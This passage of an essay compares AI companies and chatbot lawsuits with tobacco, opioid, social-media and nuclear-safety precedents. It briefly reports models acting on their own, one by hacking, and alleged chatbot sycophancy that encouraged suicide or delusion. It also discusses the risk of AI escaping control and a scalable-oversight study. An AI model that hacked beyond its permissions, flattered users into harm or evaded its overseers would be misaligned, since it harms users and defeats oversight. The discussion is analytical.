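The 2013 debate is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, because it took place eight years before his company existed, too early to be marketing for it. The survey is a little weaker than it looks. Alexander treats academics as independent, but Abdalla and Abdalla found that most computer science professors whose funding they could trace had financial ties to the industry. Critics disagree about the industry's influence, however, which weakens this objection. One holds that industry money makes academics complacent about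 AI, and another that the industry wants everyone terrified. If industry money can be used to explain both complacency and terror, it doesn't explain why anyone holds either attitude.

A further reply is that the warnings harm the companies, which sensible marketing would not do. A statement is better evidence of what a company believes if making it insincerely would harm the company, and by that test the warnings alone are poor evidence. CBS News noted in November 2025 that they had not stopped Anthropic from gaining customers. Around 300,000 businesses used Claude and brought in about 80% of the company's revenue. Anthropic did suffer when the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, but according to CBS News the dispute was over its refusal to let the government use its AI without restrictions. The dispute shows that the company will accept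 losses for a principle, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction is bad for business.

Admissions of specific failures are more persuasive. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) recounts how Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had acted on their own, in Anthropic's case by hacking. Regulators and rivals can use such disclosures against the companies that make them. In September Amodei said that the industry should slow down. Slowing down would hurt Anthropic much less if every company did it than if Anthropic did it alone, so we can infer little about his motives from the request itself.

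This argument may focus too much on motives. The cigarette companies' reassurances deserved distrust because the companies gained from reassuring people. If AI companies gain from alarming people, their warnings deserve the same distrust. But a self-interested warning can still be true, so the sensible response is again to have somebody else check. Hiscott also warns that legislators who believe only the industry understands the problem may leave it to supervise itself. That could happen even if the executives sincerely believe their warnings.

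None of Alexander's replies answers a complaint from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic has concentrated too much on possible catastrophes and too little on ordinary failures of the chatbots people already use. A company can sincerely worry about future catastrophes and still neglect present harms. Technology companies also still use the tobacco industry's old argument about present harms. Kayser-Bril mentions that experts for Meta and YouTube recently argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

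### Environmentalists at an oil company

The comparison with oil companies raises the separate question of whether people who fear AI should work for the companies that build it. In 2022 Scott Alexander asked his readers to imagine that oil executives and environmental campaigners belonged to one friendly profession, socialised together and sometimes swapped jobs. That would be absurd, but the AI field looked rather like it. Two of the largest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing most to make AI more powerful.

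Taken literally, the analogy implies that someone who thinks AI could end the world should not join a frontier developer, just as a climate activist should not drill for oil. Alexander gave several reasons against this conclusion. People worried about AI had helped found the leading companies. Public shaming would hurt the companies most sensitive to it, and they would lose their lead to others that cared less, or to China. Safety researchers inside the companies also got funding and access to the newest models, and a hostile campaign might turn other AI researchers against them.

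The argument that stopping would pass the lead to somebody worse applies to oil as well as AI. An oil company that stops drilling leaves the market to its competitors, but few environmentalists accept that as a reason to drill. The relevant difference, if there is one, is whether the staff can make the product safe. Burning oil releases carbon dioxide however many environmentalists the oil company employs, whereas an engineer at an aircraft maker can prevent crashes. If AI safety is like preventing crashes, the obvious place to work on it is at the companies that build AI. If nobody will learn how to control very powerful AI before somebody builds it, the safety team mainly helps the company sell its products and look responsible. Whether the oil comparison holds therefore depends on how hard it is to learn to control such AI, and people who otherwise largely agree disagree about that.

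The cigarette companies' files suggest another reason why it matters whether insiders can speak publicly. Teague, Yeaman and Green knew things that the public learned decades later, and only because courts forced the companies to release their files. An employee who can publish test results, or resign and talk about them, can inform the public without waiting for a court. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Few employees can be expected to give up as much money as Kokotajlo risked, which is why Casper and colleagues included whistleblower protection on their list. In February 2025 they found such protection in China and the European Union, but not in Britain or the United States.

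## Cigarettes, opioids and social media in lawsuits over chatbots

Lawyers who sue chatbot makers today often say they are following the tobacco lawyers' example. Cigarette companies won almost every case for forty years before courts made them open their files, so it matters which part of the tobacco litigation today's lawyers copy.

### Why smokers lost and states won

Between 1954 and the early 1990s, smokers and their families brought hundreds of lawsuits against tobacco companies, which paid no damages in any of them. In the early cases the companies argued that they could not have foreseen the harm. From 1966 every packet sold in the United States carried a warning, so they could argue instead that smokers had known the risk and chosen it. They made this argument while publicly denying that cigarettes caused cancer. Jurors still tended to accept it, and many plaintiffs ran out of money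 before a jury heard them.

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey, who had smoked since the 1940s, died of lung cancer in 1984. Four years later a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages for a smoker's death, though the jurors thought Cipollone was 80% responsible. An appeals court threw out the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labelling law barred some of the family's claims about inadequate warnings, and the family dropped the case. The warning label, which Congress had meant to protect smokers, thus helped shield the companies from lawsuits. AI executives who warn about their products might one day benefit in a similar way, although a warning about human extinction would do little to alert a parent to the danger of a chatbot discussing suicide.

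In 1994, somebody sent thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. The same year, Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, sued the tobacco companies for what his state had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. The companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, because the plaintiff was a state. A state could also use statistics to argue that cigarettes had raised its total medical bill, without proving what had caused any one patient's cancer.

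Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately, for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 states settled with the four largest manufacturers for an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years. Payments continue after that, rising with inflation and falling if cigarette sales fall. The companies agreed to give up cartoon characters, most outdoor advertising and branded merchandise, to stop targeting young people in their marketing, to close the Council for Tobacco Research and to put their documents online. They also paid for a foundation that campaigns against smoking. The states dropped their claims for medical costs, but individual smokers kept the right to sue. Cigarettes stayed on sale, and higher prices covered much of the cost of the settlement.

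Four legal ideas carry over to chatbots. A product has a defective design if its maker could reasonably have designed it to be safer. A seller fails to warn if it does not disclose a danger that it knew or should have known about and that users would not have recognised themselves. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would probably not have happened without the defect or the failure to warn. The user's own choice is a defence, so people who knowingly accepted a risk or misused the product may recover less money or none.

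Opioid painkillers are in one respect a closer analogy to chatbots than cigarettes are, because they do much good when doctors prescribe them properly. An affiliate of Purdue Pharma admitted in 2007 that it had marketed OxyContin as less addictive than it was. States and cities later sued many companies in the supply chain, and in 2021 Johnson & Johnson and three distributors agreed to a settlement of up to $26 billion. So a product's benefits do not excuse its maker for lying about its dangers. But also in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The state had relied on public nuisance, the law against interfering with a right that everybody shares, and the court held that this law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. States are now suing technology companies on the same theory.

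### Social media as the intermediate case

In March 2026 Senator Ed Markey declared that Big Tech's "Big Tobacco moment" had arrived, as Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, recounts. He was talking about social media. Thousands of plaintiffs accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing their platforms to addict children. Judges pick a few of these cases as test trials, to show both sides what the rest may be worth. AFP's *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) and Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, describe how the first ones went, and the main results of the year are these:

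| Case | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., a young woman, against Meta and YouTube (Los Angeles) | In March a jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million | The judge refused a new trial in June; Meta appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta, consumer protection | In March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were | A second trial, on public nuisance |
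| New Mexico against Meta, public nuisance | In August a judge ordered $567 million for treatment and other remedies | Meta said it would appeal |
| Nearly all the other states against Meta | In August Meta settled for up to $18 billion, during the trial | Florida refused to join |
| Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., against all four companies (Los Angeles) | All four had settled by 2 November | Lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027 |

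Meta's settlement with the states is worth $17 billion according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), and up to $18 billion according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). By Meta's account, reported in the latter, about $12.7 billion goes to the states in any case, and the rest depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. Spread over ten years, the full $18 billion would be a yearly payment of less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta denies the allegations. It will limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent agrees to more, block their access at night and admit an independent auditor. Like the cigarette companies, Meta will pay for years, change how it treats young customers and go on selling its product.

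Section 230 protects platforms from suits over what their users post, but in K.G.M.'s case Judge Carolyn Kuhl avoided it by separating content from design. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she told jurors to ignore the content of the posts, and later found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she viewed. Meta calls this an attempt to evade Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. It has appealed the verdict, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

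Bryan Biedscheid, the judge in Santa Fe, New Mexico, drew the line between design and content differently. He ordered Meta to limit teenagers' monthly use and to restrict notifications. But he said that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from making Meta change its algorithm, endless feed or autoplay, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). A Los Angeles jury could thus award damages for the effects of a design that he felt unable to change. Until the appeals courts rule, lawyers for chatbot users cannot rely on the distinction between design and content.

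Another drawback of settlements is that they spare executives from testifying and keep internal documents out of public view, as AFP points out. In the tobacco cases, the documents may have been worth more to the public than the money. Before Meta settled the states' case, former employee Arturo Béjar testified at the trial that internal studies found far more harmful experiences among young users than the company acknowledged. Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify but did not because of the settlement.

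### Three suits over chatbots

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. In her suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that the chatbot had carried on a romance with him and urged him to "come home" after he told it he was thinking of suicide. She argued that the product was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let both claims proceed. The parties settled early in 2026, as The Wall Street Journal's *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* notes, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

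Lawyers disagree about how much the Garcia ruling established. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it decided that a chatbot is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's side, says it left the question open. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas expressed in it, and only to decide whether the case could continue. The label matters because product liability law does not apply to services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service".

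In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions for suicide and encouraged him to use them. They claim defective design and failure to warn. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies the chatbot caused his death and blames his "misuse" of it. OpenAI points out that its terms forbid asking for advice on self-harm. It also says that Raine told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he had turned to for help ignored him.

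Cigarette makers could tell a jury that a smoker had chosen the risk, but not that the smoker had misused the cigarette, since cigarettes kill people who use them exactly as intended. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, answers that Adam used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work. If so, the terms of service are a weak defence, because OpenAI was far better able than a 16-year-old to stop such a conversation.

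In February 2026 the San Francisco court began to handle Raine's case together with eleven others against OpenAI. Coordinating the cases saves work but is not a ruling on their merits. Five of the eight cases that the lawyers first put forward involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three later lawsuits from October, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two by people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

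Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, was the first by a state against OpenAI, and it also names the company's head, Sam Altman. According to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026), the attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and breaches of product liability law. The harms he lists include suicides and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Police say the accused gunman consulted ChatGPT about weapons and the best place on campus to attack. In response to an earlier suit over the shooting, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged a crime. In September a federal judge returned Florida's case to the state courts, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).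 The ruling settled where the case belongs and did not address its merits.

Uthmeier's original accusation closely follows the tobacco cases. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office), he accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. His next move, on 28 September, had no tobacco precedent. He asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, relying mainly on what the industry's leaders say openly. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he quoted their admissions that they do not fully understand their technology and cannot slow down unless governments make them. The Wall Street Journal's report from late October mentions the request but no decision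 on it.

Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of both hiding and admitting the dangers of its technology. The accusations are compatible if they concern different dangers. A company could speak openly about the risks of superintelligence while saying nothing about what its chatbot does to lonely teenagers. But each accusation then needs its own evidence, and Altman's remarks about the pace of AI development don't show that anyone at OpenAI suppressed a warning about suicide.

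### Evidence that the product causes the harm

By the time the states sued the tobacco companies, nobody could seriously dispute that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began to follow tens of thousands of British doctors. Five years later they reported that lung cancer killed 1.66 in every thousand heavy smokers a year, about 24 times the rate of 0.07 per thousand among non-smokers. In American cohorts followed between 2000 and 2010, the ratio was about 25 for both men and women.

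A ratio that large also helps to prove causation in an individual case. If smokers get lung cancer 25 times as often as otherwise similar non-smokers, then about 24 of every 25 cases among smokers would not have happened without smoking. A smoker with lung cancer can therefore say that cigarettes probably caused it. For a ratio R, the share of cases due to the exposure is (R − 1)/R, so R has to exceed 2 before the statistic alone can show that the product probably caused a particular case.

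No effect of that size is known for chatbots. In January 2026 Roy Perlis and colleagues published a survey of nearly 21,000 American adults in *JAMA Network Open*. People who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate symptoms of depression. Even if AI use caused the whole difference, it would account for less than a quarter of the cases among daily users. AI use may have caused none of it, because the survey measured AI use and depression at a single point in time, and depressed people may turn to chatbots more.

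In a four-week experiment reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation. Participants who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This result most resembles the allegations in court, but it is only a correlation because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

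These studies measured loneliness and low mood, whereas the lawsuits are mostly about suicide and psychosis. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so one would expect about 0.01 deaths among 981 people over four weeks, and a study of that size could not have detected a doubling of the risk. OpenAI has data on far more people. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal, since any group of that size includes many people in despair, but it does mean that ChatGPT's replies could affect the safety of many people. A study comparing later deaths among similar people who used chatbots in different ways would show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide, but outsiders can't easily do one because the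 companies hold the records.

In another respect, the chatbot plaintiffs have better evidence than smokers had, because a transcript records what the chatbot told a particular user, and smokers had no such record of what cigarettes did to their lungs. If ChatGPT explained a method of suicide to someone who then used it, a jury can read the exchange and judge its influence without a cohort study. OpenAI objects that the Raines quote selectively from their son's logs, and it has given the court fuller versions under seal. Even a complete transcript can't show what he would have done without the chatbot, but it is a much better basis for a judgment than a statistic about daily users.

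### Benefits and free speech

The defence's best argument is that chatbots, unlike cigarettes, do their users a lot of good. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Eight weeks after the trial began, symptoms of depression had fallen by 51% on average among users with depression, a clearly larger improvement than among participants on the waiting list. Therabot's makers designed it for therapy and staff monitored its conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about unsupervised use of ChatGPT. But unlike any trial of cigarettes and lung cancer, it does show that the technology can relieve a condition that plaintiffs accuse it of worsening.

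Benefits change what a court can sensibly ask for. A cigarette maker has no safe design to adopt, because smoke does the damage, and this is partly why the 1998 settlement dealt with marketing. A chatbot can break off a conversation, refer the user to a crisis line or stop agreeing with a delusion. The plaintiffs in San Francisco accordingly attack a "sycophantic design", meaning that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to please people when it should have contradicted them. This is a claim about one feature, and it could succeed even if ChatGPT helps most of its users. (A refusal can do harm too, if it sends a desperate person away from the only conversation they were willing to have.)

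Free speech is a harder question for chatbots than for cigarettes or Instagram. Section 230 probably gives a chatbot's maker little help, because the chatbot composes its own replies. For the same reason, Judge Kuhl's separation of design from content works less well. An endless feed may harm a user whatever it contains, but the allegations in Raine and Garcia are about what chatbots told two boys. In Garcia, Character.AI argued that its users have a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's words. The judge in that case allowed the company to invoke that right but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. If higher courts rule that it is protected, plaintiffs will have to show that a design choice caused the harm independently of the words it produced, which may be impossible in a conversation.

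Courts may also reject claims because of the type of injury. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed a gambler's claims against the betting company DraftKings, holding that the state's product liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq. That requirement may rule out claims over months of delusion, although a suicide meets it.

### People who never used the product

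Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had fed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit over Soelberg's death merely because another, over his mother's, was under way in a state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge reasoned that the two suits raise different questions. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT encourages harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death, and the federal case concerns whether it encourages self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's.

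The families of the Florida State victims are in a similar position. The tobacco companies' most successful defence, that smokers chose the risk, does not apply to their relatives. OpenAI argues instead that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss the families' amended suits. Causation is harder to prove here than in Raine because the deaths resulted from another person's crime.

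Public nuisance law was designed for harm that spreads. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes Biedscheid comparing Meta's platforms to a factory whose smoke fouls everyone's air, because the damage reaches families, schools, hospitals and the police. He could equally have used second-hand smoke, and either comparison would suit a state that pays for the consequences of chatbot use. In each of these examples, though, the harm has already happened, somebody can measure it, and there is a company to pay for it.

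The disasters that worry many critics of frontier developers have none of these features. An AI system that helped to cause an epidemic, or that escaped human control, could injure millions of people who had never opened a chatbot, and no company could pay the damages. A developer that expects to go bankrupt at, say, $500 billion in damages has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster ten times larger than one of that size. Lawsuits therefore give companies too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. The states could also wait for the medical bills before they sued the cigarette companies, whereas Uthmeier is trying to avoid waiting by asking for a halt to OpenAI's new models. To grant his request, a judge would have to act on an estimate of what might happen, without the decades of deaths that made the case against cigarettes.

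## Nuclear power and the acceptable chance of disaster

Nuclear regulators have to license a new type of reactor before anyone can observe how often it melts down, so they rely on estimates. Engineers calculate the probability of a meltdown from smaller failures that they have seen many times. Some people who want stricter rules for AI think frontier developers should have to produce a similar estimate and show that it is low enough.

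### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

A reactor's fuel continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it can overheat and melt. Engineers call this core damage and estimate its probability using probabilistic risk assessment. They start with initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and use operating records to estimate how often each occurs. An event tree sets out what could happen next, depending on which safety systems work and what the operators do. For each safety system, a fault tree traces a possible failure back to its components. A training course for regulators, *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff*, gives the example of a system that works if two of its three pumps run.

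According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, analysts calculate the probability of each combination of failures, add the probabilities of those that lead to the same outcome, and multiply the sum by the frequency of the event that starts the sequence. The NRC calls the total for all sequences that end in a damaged core the core damage frequency. Engineers usually state it per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year.

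Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. When both fail, the operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If the generators fail independently, the core damage frequency from power cuts is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or two in a million per reactor-year. Suppose also that in one power cut out of 500, a flood has disabled both generators at once. Both then fail in 0.0004 + 0.002 = 0.0024 of power cuts, and the core damage frequency rises to twelve in a million. An analyst who forgot about floods would underestimate that frequency by a factor of six.

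Core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, because a containment building may hold the radioactive material. Later stages of the analysis estimate how much material would escape and whom it would harm.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their risk of cancer death from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of cancer death from all other causes. Kadak (2008), in a lecture at MIT, converted these goals into yearly risks of five in ten million for prompt death and two in a million for cancer death.

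What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains that designers usually aim at simpler targets because effects on health are hard to calculate. They try to keep the core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material at one in 100,000. People who speak of a "nuclear standard" for AI often mean the core damage target, but it is not a legal limit. The 1986 policy statement was not a regulation, and the NRC has said its safety goals are "goals", not limits.

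### What three accidents say about the estimates

Commercial reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, three major accidents have destroyed the cores of five reactors: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. If every reactor had the same core damage frequency and accidents struck independently, the chance of at least three accidents would be as follows:

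| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the NRC's target) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (a large American study of 1975) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is therefore compatible with the NRC's target, but not with reactors having been ten times better than that on average. Japanese utilities now report frequencies roughly between one in a million and one in 100,000 for their plants. These estimates may be right, since operators have made many improvements since 2011, but the worldwide record can't confirm them.

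Defenders of the method reply that an average over all reactors is a poor guide to any particular one. The Chernobyl reactor had no full containment building, and Western regulators would not have licensed its design. This is fair, but the accidents also show what risk assessments tend to miss. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the operators had disabled safety systems to run a test. The wave that hit Fukushima was more than twice as high as the plant was designed for, and it flooded most of the backup generators at once, much like the flood in the invented example.

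Experts can also disagree widely about the same plant. Devanney, a critic of the method, compares the NRC's and plant operators' estimates of how much a discovered fault had raised the core damage frequency. In all five serious cases he shows, the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and in one the NRC's number is 800 times the operator's. Devanney calls both sets of numbers meaningless. Five cases, all chosen from the most serious findings, don't justify that conclusion, but a reactor's official figure is clearly much less exact than it looks.

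### Russell's standard

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants AI to meet a stricter standard than nuclear reactors because it could do more harm. In an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he put the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million a year. He reasoned that the acceptable chance of human extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

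Russell's meltdown figure is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's target for core damage. His conclusion also depends on converting total risk to yearly risk, a step he left out. Whitworth lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe from heads of AI companies, including 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The safety standards are yearly, so the 10% total has to be spread over time. Over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, which gives Russell's range. Dividing the full 10% by one in 100 million would make AI seem ten million times too dangerous.

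Few people who quote such estimates are thinking of a whole century. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI do what people intend, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, and it exceeds the various standards by these amounts:

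| Standard | Acceptable risk per year | A 1% yearly risk is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, NRC target | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| One in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Early death of a neighbour, NRC goal | 1 in 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Meltdown, Russell | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Extinction, Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 1 million to 10 million |

The popular claim that a 10% risk is 100,000 times too high for a one-in-a-million standard assumes that both numbers are totals. If the standard is per year and the estimate covers ten years, the factor is 10,000.

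The NRC's goal for a neighbour's risk of early death makes the fairest comparison, because it doesn't require a judgement about how much worse extinction is than a meltdown. Extinction would kill everyone, so a 1% yearly chance of extinction gives each person a 1% yearly chance of dying that way. Even someone who cared only about their own survival would face 20,000 times the risk that the NRC considers acceptable for people next to a power plant. Russell's stricter standard adds the judgement that killing everyone at once is worse than killing the same number of people separately. Most people probably agree, but the NRC's goals don't include that judgement.

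It is also unclear whether the yearly limit should apply to each AI model or to all of them together. Regulators know where every nuclear reactor is and can set a target for each. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because both could do irreversible harm worldwide, but notes that AI models spread cheaply once their makers release them. If each model had its own limit, the total risk could grow with the number of models, while governments would have to divide a shared limit among competing companies. Russell has asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as NDTV reported. The nuclear industry similarly sets a stricter target for a large release than for core damage.

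### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for AI safety, wants AI companies themselves to calculate the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. He and three students proposed calling this probability the "Compton constant". Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), follows the model of numerical safety standards for reactors and aircraft, although it wrongly describes the NRC's core damage target as a legal requirement. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", Tegmark told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He thinks that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

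The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American project to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer told him that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off nuclear reactions in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. If such a reaction had spread, it would have destroyed all life on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published her account of a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

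That number has changed in the retelling. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck's "three in one million". The Guardian and Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* both give one in three million. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000, which is 90 times the Guardian's figure.

Hans Bethe, who directed the project's theoretical physicists, denied there had ever been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he wrote in the 1970s, after another physicist had repeated Buck's figure. A report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explains why. However hot a patch of air becomes, it loses energy through radiation faster than nuclear reactions can supply it, so the reaction dies out. The report remained classified until 1973, according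 to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which helps to explain why Buck's version went unchallenged. But the report's conclusion was less definite than Bethe's. Its last sentence, quoted in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

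The story supports part of what Tegmark wants. Scientists noticed that their project might destroy the world and checked before they went ahead. But they could check because they knew how heated air gains and loses energy. Nobody has such equations for whether an AI would try to escape human control or whether it would succeed. Tegmark told The Guardian that his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The 2025 paper estimates how often a weaker AI model could successfully supervise a stronger one in four games, with success rates from 9% to 52%. Engels and colleagues describe the games as simplified and look forward to more realistic tests that would give a better estimate, but until someone runs those tests, the Compton constant is unknown.

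Their most useful addition to the debate is a formula for a gamble that developers repeat. If each new generation of AI has a probability p of escaping control for good, and a new one arrives after every interval τ, the probability of still being in control at time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

If the chance of losing control is p = 10% per generation, the chance of remaining in control falls below half after seven generations. A standard for a single model can therefore look strict and still permit a disaster in the long run.

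### Would you board the plane?

Nearly everyone can imagine being on a plane, but most people have never heard of core damage frequency. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin popularised the comparison between AI and an unsafe plane in *The New York Times* in March 2023, when they asked whether readers would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. In September 2026, Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

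The "half" and the "10%" came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. It contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Some were asked to estimate the probability that humans would fail to control future advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%, so half of those who answered gave at least that much. But the organisers put different questions to different groups, and only 162 people answered this one.

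People who repeated the result often simplified it. According to a summary of *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. This omits that the question also covered humans losing power without going extinct, and that only 162 people answered it. Those respondents were asked about a failure to control AI, which is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Another group in the same survey estimated the chance of the same outcomes from future AI advances in general, and their median was only 5%. Even with different respondents, a reliable method of measuring risk should not make disaster from a failure of control twice as likely as disaster from any AI-related cause.

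AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents and got the same two medians, 10% and 5%. The larger sample makes the result a more reliable measure of what researchers think. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cited against the charge of marketing, more than half of the researchers again gave at least 10%. Researchers' opinion appears stable, but it may still be wrong, and the best-known experts disagree. Estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

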